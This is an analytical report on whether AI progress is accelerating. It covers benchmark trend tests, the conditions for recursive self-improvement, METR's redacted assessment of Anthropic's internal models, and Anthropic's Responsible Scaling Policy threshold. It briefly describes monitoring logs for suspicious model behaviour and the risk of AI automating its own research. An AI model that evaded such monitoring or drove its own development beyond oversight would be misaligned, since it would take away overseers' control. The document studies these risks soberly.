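| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 19.2 |

Someone who wanted to announce an acceleration could start from GPT-5 Pro, and someone who wanted to deny one could start from o1.

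Epoch's prediction range is also wide enough that a score within it doesn't rule out a real acceleration. If progress had sped up by half on 1 January 2026, from 14 to 21 points a year, the top score would have been about 170 by the time of Astra's release, still within the range. If the pace had doubled, the score would have been about 175, outside the range. Several releases in a row above the line would be better evidence of acceleration than one, but they take months to arrive.

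In November, Zvi's *AI #195* reported, without giving a score, that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. The September trend line predicts about 168 for November, with a range of roughly 165 to 174, so only a score above 174 would have been a clear break from the trend.

### How to test for a change of slope

The simplest test fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to those after it, choosing the date that gives the best fit. The acceleration is the ratio of the second slope to the first. Epoch AI found that scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after, a ratio of 1.9. It warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, which affects the first slope.

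Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one, even if the trend has not changed. Epoch therefore used a stricter test in its April 2026 report. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, including a single straight line, two separate lines and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models, mainly over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test.

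Three of the four measures showed an acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Across the three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. However, several upward-bending curves predicted individual measures about as well, so the test can't distinguish a single increase in pace from continuing acceleration.

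The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML coding tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on these tasks, and AI companies have not focused their training on such conditions. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and training by trial and error works well. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

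### Why the slope changed

AI help is unlikely to have caused the 2024 acceleration, because Claude still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code at the start of 2025. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, estimates that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI became useful for coding. He suggests that companies were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point, in which case the faster pace may be temporary. Epoch points to more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and the arrival of reasoning models, but these came within a few months of each other, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

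Help from AI is a more plausible cause of any acceleration in 2026, but its expected effect is small. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that if AI makes researchers 1.6 times as productive, overall progress becomes only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. That would raise growth on the ECI from 14 points a year to 16.8. The rate between GPT-5 and Astra was 15.8 points a year, which is consistent with either this effect or no effect.

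The measured pace of progress can also depend on which models are compared. Todd reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about on trend when outsiders converted its score to Epoch's scale. On Anthropic's own version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. A reader replied that both results came from the same Anthropic data. The first compared Mythos Preview with the best models from every company and the second only with earlier Claude models, so Anthropic may just have been catching up with other companies.

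METR later found a steeper slope in Anthropic's internal scores, which include models that outsiders can't test. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, those scores rely on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

Public scores also lag behind the research that produces them. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, about five months before its release. Much of the research behind the model must be older still, so any AI help with research that began in summer 2026 would show up mainly in later models.

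The delay between training and release affects the line's slope only if the delay changes over time, since a constant delay moves the whole line to the right. If companies cut the delay from six months to three over one year, the public would see 15 months of progress in 12. The ECI would rise by 17.5 points instead of 14, although research was no faster. Holding models back longer for safety tests would make progress look slower.

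Saturation is still a problem when an index combines many tests. Under the formula above, going from 95% to 98% on a set of equally difficult questions takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 72%. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect model scores 98%, so the test can't measure progress beyond that score. Differences between the top models on the index then depend on the few tests that are still hard enough to separate them.

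### Are discoveries coming faster?

If AI speeds up research, new results should appear more often. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tested this in METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), using public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. They counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. They used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and warn that mistakes probably remain despite their checks.

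The clearest change was in reports of security flaws. The table covers the Firefox browser, Microsoft's products and two widely used pieces of open-source software. The fourth column gives the 2026 count as an annual rate, for comparison with 2025.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly rate against 2025 | Linked to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
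| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose by 10% on the previous six months, while the number of reported flaws rose by 45%, according to figures that METR quotes from the security company VulnCheck. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its discovery, so this gap may narrow.

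In mathematics, the number of papers grew faster than the evidence of important results. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint site rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found no increase in figures, tables or theorems per paper across several fields.

Lists of famous open problems are harder to inflate, but they are short. Mathematicians solved 13 of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. From Green's December 2025 revision of the list to mid-August 2026, mathematicians or AI systems solved two more and half of another. Even if the half-solved problem counts as solved, the earlier rate would produce three or more solutions in eight months about one time in eight.

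The seven algorithm records are the closest to AI research, and none showed a clear acceleration. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, the five contributions credited to AI systems added little to the total improvement. Stockfish, a chess program, kept improving at about its usual pace. Cunningham and Rush found the lack of a clear acceleration puzzling, because other researchers had reported cheap AI-made improvements on every optimisation problem they tried.

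They suggest several explanations for the difference between fields. People may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws, AI may be better suited to that work, or the records may be more complete. Secrecy is another possible explanation, and it matters most here. A software project has to disclose a flaw when fixing it, but an AI company that finds a cheaper way to train models has a strong incentive to keep it secret. The flat public record is therefore weak evidence about progress inside the companies.

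### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Past scores also can't show whether AI progress will start to speed up by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what that would require. Their basic model has three steps:

1. People and AI systems find better algorithms.
2. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computing power.
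3. The more capable model adds to the research effort, which leads back to the first step.

The acceleration is self-sustaining if it continues without more staff or chips. Whether it does depends on how much each new model adds to research effort. Suppose one model raises research effort by 10%, and the resulting algorithms lead to the next model. If each later model adds half as much as the one before (5%, then 2.5%, and so on), the total gain levels off at about 20%. If each adds 1.2 times as much as the one before (12%, then 14.4%, and so on), the gains keep growing.

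The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

- **r** is the return to research: how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. The paper estimates that both have tripled each year, so r is 1.
- **c** is how much better algorithms raise capability. Doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, which makes c about 6.5 in the paper's units.
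- **e** is how much one extra ECI point raises research effort.

With r at 1 and c at 6.5, e must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point would have to make research more than about 15% more productive.

The available evidence suggests that AI's uplift to engineers grows by about 9% per benchmark point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift with Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% a point, while meeting the threshold would require a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's lower estimate of about 1.6 times, which Todd cites, would give about 3% a point.

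At 9%, the three quantities multiply to about 0.56. The loop would still more than double the long-run effect of any outside boost to research, such as new staff, but it would not keep accelerating without such boosts.

This conclusion depends heavily on r. The paper cites several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and if research effort still triples each year, the threshold depends on which estimate is used.

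| Yearly improvement in algorithms | r | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate of how fast algorithms improve, the threshold would be 9%. But if algorithms improve that quickly, research effort may also have grown faster than the paper assumes. If it grew fivefold a year, the threshold would be about 11%.

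The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the authors think the effect is growing. Todd reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated a twofold uplift from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview soon afterwards. If Mythos Preview was six ECI points better, the uplift grew by about 12% per point. If it was only four and a half points better, the growth per point reaches the threshold. Both uplifts are self-reported, so they are a reason to measure e again but not evidence that the loop has become self-sustaining.

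Crossing the threshold might also produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training about 1.8 times as efficient overall, and no further improvement to it could make training more than twice as efficient. Shortages of data, computing power for experiments or human judgement could stop a burst in the same way. AI might also improve quickly at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at other work in the economy.

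Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which help produce better models. The 15% threshold leaves out this loop, partly because such loops are slower. Including it would lower the gain that research itself has to provide.

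## METR's eleven-week assessment inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR worked inside Anthropic to examine two things that public scores don't cover: the models the company keeps to itself and how much they help its researchers. In a report of 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in its research. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a checkable result.

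METR had reasons to expect a smaller acceleration, since research tends to bring diminishing returns and much of AI progress comes from using more computing power. A large acceleration would therefore need an unusual increase in something else. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's first part, the team still disagreed after seeing the evidence. Most project staff came to believe the rate was about two, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

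### Who started it and who paid

Accounts of the project's origin differ. KSL reports that Anthropic invited METR. In the podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez adds that the company wanted METR to look into a claim in its August risk report that its models had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish puts the start earlier. In a statement that ETV Bharat printed in full, he wrote that "we kicked off the process" earlier in the year because the company expected progress to keep accelerating.

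These accounts are compatible if METR and Anthropic planned the project first and added the August claim later. METR reviewed the risk report as part of the same project. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In all three accounts, Anthropic initiated the project.

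METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, so Salvaggio's word "commissioned" is accurate only in the sense that Anthropic asked for the work. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known news site.

Salvaggio's point about the share offering is harder to answer. The report came out in the month Anthropic hoped to go public. METR meant its finding as a warning, but an investor could read it as good news about the product. Anthropic therefore had less to lose from opening its records than a company whose progress had stalled. Outsiders should not expect the companies that volunteer for such reviews to be typical.

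METR disclosed a conflict of interest on its team. One member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### What METR could see

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with an effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews with key employees. thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data that Anthropic provided, which included:

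- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amount that agents spent on them
- past measurements of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms were and how strong its models were, in both pre-training and reinforcement learning
- the computing power that went into each area of training
- headcount, and which employees the company credited with which advances
- lines of code, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys by team
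- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

The records of algorithmic efficiency are particularly useful because they reflect research progress more directly than benchmark scores do. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the computing power, researchers can measure the gain before anyone builds a large model with it.

Anthropic also gave METR a lot of time with two of its researchers, who METR believes know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this acceleration. The researchers collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. METR could hardly have understood the data in eleven weeks without their help, but relying on them also meant that Anthropic's specialists influenced which analyses METR saw.

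In a few cases Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive, and the agreed scope of the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. The plan also included checking how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### How the index gives 1.9

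Anthropic scores its models on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast these scores rose before and after October 2025:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points a year since October 2025}}{\text{points a year before October 2025}}$$

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of forum posts, puts the recent trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year, so Anthropic's scores rose about as much in one year as they had in the two years before.

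The ratio is sensitive to errors in the scores from around October 2025, because those scores end the earlier period and begin the later one. Suppose the index rose 24 points in the 19 months before that date and 29 points in the year after it. If the October 2025 scores were three points too low, the earlier gain would be 27 points and the later one 26, and the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.5.

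METR considered this kind of error possible. Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration was 1.4, rather than 1.9, when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor measure of ability, and the 1.4 would deserve less weight.

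Other choices in the analysis gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval, so uncertainty about how to analyse the scores matters at least as much as random variation in them. Even the lowest result is above 1, but an acceleration of 1.1 would be too small for anyone outside the company to notice.

### What the unreleased models added

METR's graph includes three recent models that outsiders could not use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October.

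Without these models, the scores have a simpler explanation. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, scored well above earlier Claude models. Perhaps Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos, for example by training a larger model, and then continued improving its models at the old pace.

Later models provide a test of the idea, because a single jump would not change how fast scores rise afterwards. The table shows how many points Anthropic would gain in the six months after a jump if its earlier pace was 15 points a year. The middle row uses a slope that dprkay found to fit the graph "quite well".

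| Explanation | Points a year after Mythos | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old pace | 15 | 7.6 |
| A jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 25 | 12.4 |
| No jump, but a faster pace since October 2025 | 29 | 14.5 |

The internal models scored too high for the explanation in the top row to be right, and dprkay agrees that METR's data rule it out. The other two explanations differ by only about two points after six months, which is too little to tell them apart with only three models. Which one is correct matters for the future, because Anthropic can't count on another jump like Mythos every year.

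The three models may also provide less evidence than three independent models would. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on the graph as two public models, with scores 1.6 to 1.7 points apart. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same pre-trained model. If so, the internal versions mostly show how much Anthropic can gain from further training, and Model 4 is the only one of the three that clearly extends the trend.

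Anthropic had already published its own estimates. In September it put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in the system card for Opus 5.5, and it later reported 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the margin of error. METR's data are more useful for ruling out a single jump than for raising the estimate.

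### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic trains its models with more computing power every year, but that can't by itself explain why progress sped up. If the company had quadrupled its training compute in each of the past three years, the extra compute would have added about the same number of points each year. Compute could explain the speedup only if it had grown at a faster rate. METR had the figures for each area of training and was "confident" that compute growth had not sped up.

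The finding covers only training. Running research agents also takes a lot of computing power, and Anthropic could have bought more of it at any time. So although METR ruled out bigger training runs as the cause, the benefit it attributes to AI still includes whatever Anthropic gained by running more agents.

Rodriguez mentions three other causes that could have started the acceleration (a hiring spree, a large new source of data and a research breakthrough), but reports that none of them can explain why it has lasted so long. METR similarly believes that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

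The 80% applies to the extra progress, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be moving 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. If a is the acceleration and s is AI's share of it, the pace without AI is

$$1 + (1 - s)(a - 1)$$

METR was unsure of both numbers, and the uncertainties combine. The table compares the 80% estimate with a 50% share, which is just short of a majority.

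| Acceleration | Pace without AI if its share is 80% | Pace without AI if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2 |

In the central case, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be. With an acceleration of 1.3, progress is at most about 1.2 times as fast.

The strongest public challenge to the 80% came from the forum user nostalgebraist, who posted it after METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. nostalgebraist pointed out that the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI, which had begun training models to reason at length. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, so nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's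 may have come from the same improvement in training, a year later.

METR's account is consistent with part of this, since it already attributes much of the acceleration in late 2025 to other causes. But scores have risen at roughly the same faster rate since October 2025. If AI's share of the acceleration was small at first and is 80% now, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. This could have happened, because a new training method brings its biggest gains early, while AI help improves with each model. Such a coincidence still needs evidence, and the public graph doesn't provide any.

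A few more releases would help decide between the two explanations. If Anthropic was catching up with a method OpenAI already had, its scores should keep rising at about 29 points a year or rise more slowly. If AI is responsible and keeps getting better at research, their growth should speed up. METR reports that some of Anthropic's growth rates have recently increased again, which would favour AI as the cause.

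Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that it can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. The researchers also described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. METR therefore found evidence that AI accelerates research, but none that it can build its successor autonomously.

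### Why METR gave the staff polls little weight

Anthropic's employees described a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express gives this as an average, while Infobae describes it as an upper figure. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had estimated half that.

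METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree. An informal poll is also no substitute for the better staff surveys METR had recommended in May.

If the 12 is an average, a few extreme answers may also have inflated it. For example, if nine people answer 4 and one answers 84, the average is 12.

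The polls don't have to be right for METR's estimate to be right. Under Todd's rule of thumb, a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity makes overall progress 1.2 times as fast. If the same relation holds for larger gains, progress grows with productivity raised to the power 0.39:

$$12^{0.39} \approx 2.6 \qquad\qquad 3.7^{0.39} \approx 1.7$$

A true twelvefold productivity gain would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is more than METR attributes to AI. METR's central estimate, that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, would require only about a 3.7-fold productivity gain. METR described the polls and interviews as "consistent with" AI doubling the pace of progress. That is true but not very informative, because the answers would be consistent with METR's estimate even if employees had overestimated their gains threefold.

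### The missing bottleneck

METR saw no evidence that anything would seriously hold back Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. It considered limits on better algorithms, on computing power for training and experiments, and on data. METR therefore concluded that there was a "significant risk" of even faster acceleration.

METR was not confident in this conclusion. Its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven-week project as Anthropic supplied more detail, and its team of two and a half people might have revised their view again with more time. thezvi's summary, that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way", leaves out this doubt.

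A bottleneck also may not appear until research speeds up. A cluster with spare capacity today could have a long queue once AI doubles the number of experiments researchers propose. Forecasting bottlenecks therefore requires estimating how fast demand will grow, and outsiders can't check how METR did this because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### Reasons the estimate could be too low or too high

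METR listed three reasons it might be underestimating the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and an average over the whole year would hide this. AI may take over more research tasks and speed up progress further. Finally, the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the practical effects of new models.

METR gives two reasons its estimate may be too high. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison. Causes other than AI may also have contributed more than METR believes.

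The last reason is that the index consists of tasks with checkable answers. The Associated Press reports METR's concern that progress may have sped up only on tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and not on "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Suppose each kind of work accounts for half of a model's usefulness. If the rate of progress doubled on checkable tasks and stayed the same on messy ones, overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast, but the index would show it as twice as fast.

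This uncertainty is a particular problem for a claim about research. Choosing a promising question and abandoning a bad approach are messy tasks, so an index that leaves out messy tasks could miss the most important bottleneck.

Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. On 20 November METR published evidence from its own tests of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also "getting harder to measure". METR can run these tests without Anthropic's internal data, but the results can't replace scores for models that only Anthropic has.

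### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and METR could not overrule it. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR could also freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. OpenAI had kept more control over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table listing what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, other key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

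| Conclusion | What the public can examine | What the public can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast | A graph with the scores of released and internal models | The internal models and most of the benchmarks |
| The overall pace has about doubled | The scores and METR's reasons for doubt | Estimates of algorithmic progress and other intermediate measures |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Staff polls and a summary of the interviews | Most of the reasoning, according to Rodriguez |
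| No clear bottleneck for 12 months | METR's summary | The analysis of each bottleneck |

Outsiders can dispute the 1.9, as dprkay and nostalgebraist did, because they have scores to plot, but they can only decide whether to trust METR on the 80%. thezvi suspects the hidden evidence is stronger than the public case. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Another team with the same access might reasonably have reached a different number.

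McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the information is commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

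His argument about safety is reasonable for some of the material. If one training technique caused much of the acceleration, a detailed description could help every competitor. The argument is less convincing for a summary such as the share of progress due to better algorithms, because competitors would learn little from it about how to make the same progress. Commercial interest and safety are both reasons for secrecy here, so outsiders can't tell which one motivated a particular redaction.

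METR said that the report does not achieve "transparency about the evidence" and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important. thezvi accepted the redactions as necessary for access but wanted fewer of them. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the full report without giving it to competitors.

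### How forecasters reacted

Some forecasters had expected much less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi, and the top of that range only matches the low figure that METR would not find surprising.

In April, Redwood Research had also considered it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Its standard was demanding, since AI would have to be as useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. By the rule of thumb above, METR's central estimate for October implies that AI was making staff about 3.7 times as productive, close to the level Redwood had doubted six months earlier. Anthropic had better models by October, so Redwood may have been right in April even if METR was right in October.

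thezvi was surprised mainly that others were surprised. Employees of the leading companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up, and he had already taken that into account. He therefore changed his own forecasts only slightly. He also passed on an extrapolation by Todd, based on Anthropic's figures for how much research Claude leads. If those figures keep rising as they have, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The underlying index covers only a few months of work.

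*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) went further, arguing that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. Her conclusion depends on the pace continuing to rise, and there is much less public evidence for that than for the single doubling METR found at Anthropic. If the pace held steady after that doubling, it would produce 29 points a year indefinitely.

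All of these forecasters were responding to the same report, so their reactions do not independently confirm it. If METR misjudged AI's share of the acceleration, the forecasters also changed their forecasts too much.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, because models are better at it than he had realised and are improving faster. He became only moderately more confident in an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after full automation even without additional computing power.

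Davidson considers each step of a feedback loop in which better models increase the amount of research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The report raised his estimate of the first effect considerably but changed his view of the second much less. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power contradicts the strictest bottleneck theories, but a shortage could still appear later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers would need bigger training runs to discover or use them.

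Davidson's view of the last step depends on what caused the acceleration. If AI supplied much more research labour, that labour largely explains the extra progress. If nostalgebraist is right that AI supplied little extra labour, research must have become more productive for a time, as it did when companies began training models to reason. Davidson concludes that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must think at least one step is stronger than they had believed, even if they doubt METR's 80%.

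## Anthropic's own threshold for AI-driven acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy calls for extra precautions when progress doubles, so METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled has practical consequences for the company. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had not reached that point, but by 10 November it had told investors that it had reached it.

### How the policy defines a doubling

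Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, has a threshold for AI that can fully automate, or "otherwise dramatically accelerate", the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold covers several fields, including energy and weapons, but for now Anthropic checks only AI research.

There are two ways to meet it. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $4 billion would qualify. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating AI research. Anthropic considers this to have happened if two conditions hold:

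1. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares the pace with both "the rate we'd expect" and "the fastest rate of extended progress we've observed", in each case "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". Extended progress means progress over at least three model generations.
2. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, and not just more staff, computing power or general productivity. If the trend continues, it must also seem likely to bring "even greater acceleration".

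Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic's example is a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. On an index measured in points, a lab that used to gain 15 points a year would have to gain 30.

By Todd's rule of thumb for how productivity affects progress, AI would have to make researchers about six times as productive, not just twice, to double the pace of progress.

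Anthropic added this distinction in April, after readers pointed out that version 3.0 could mean either kind of doubling. Version 3.0 also used AI progress from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. Version 3.4 names no period, so outsiders don't know what pace a doubling would be measured against.

### What crossing it requires

Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped an earlier pledge to do so unless it could be certain that its AI would be safe. The current policy lists what Anthropic plans to do instead:

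- fund ambitious projects to protect its systems against the world's best-equipped attackers
- log all critical AI development, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders in its bug-bounty programme
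- publish risk reports on all of this, with a review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

Some of these plans come from Anthropic's safety roadmap, whose goals the company describes as "not hard commitments". The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as making a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of them used to be Anthropic's own commitments.

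The external review is a firmer obligation. Anthropic must arrange it if a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The reviewer sees almost the whole report, assesses whether the redactions were justified and has 30 days to comment publicly.

Anthropic also commits to delaying development if it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will wait until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. This commitment is unlikely to apply while OpenAI's models score about as well as Anthropic's.

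Most of these duties depend on Anthropic's own judgement that it has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, have the final say on each risk report.

### The February and August risk reports

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's updated review, the argument for this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

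METR's most important objection to Anthropic's argument was that Anthropic had not considered that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work itself. That possibility is the second way to meet the threshold, and a survey showing that no model can replace a researcher wouldn't rule it out. METR recommended that Anthropic also report evidence that would show an acceleration earlier.

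The next report came out in mid-August and covered models up to 15 July. It included Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos but would remain internal, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not test one of the most important models in the report.

Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold, but it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. The policy requires a comparison both with the past and with how fast the work would be going without AI. In press accounts of the report, SiliconANGLE described the first comparison, quoting a doubling beyond "pre-AI-acceleration rates", and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described the second.

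The public report stated that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2", without giving an exact figure. This wording comes from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as its second author. METR, which read the private version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97.

"Less than a factor of 2" could describe 1.2 as well as 1.97, so a reader could not have known how close the result was to 2. The result was also too close to establish whether the true value is below 2. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true value is above 2.

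METR therefore found it "plausible" in November that the July models had already crossed the threshold. But Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

The policy allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside its board, to request an outside review of any risk report. The Trust had not requested one for the August report when thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recommended that it do so next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway.

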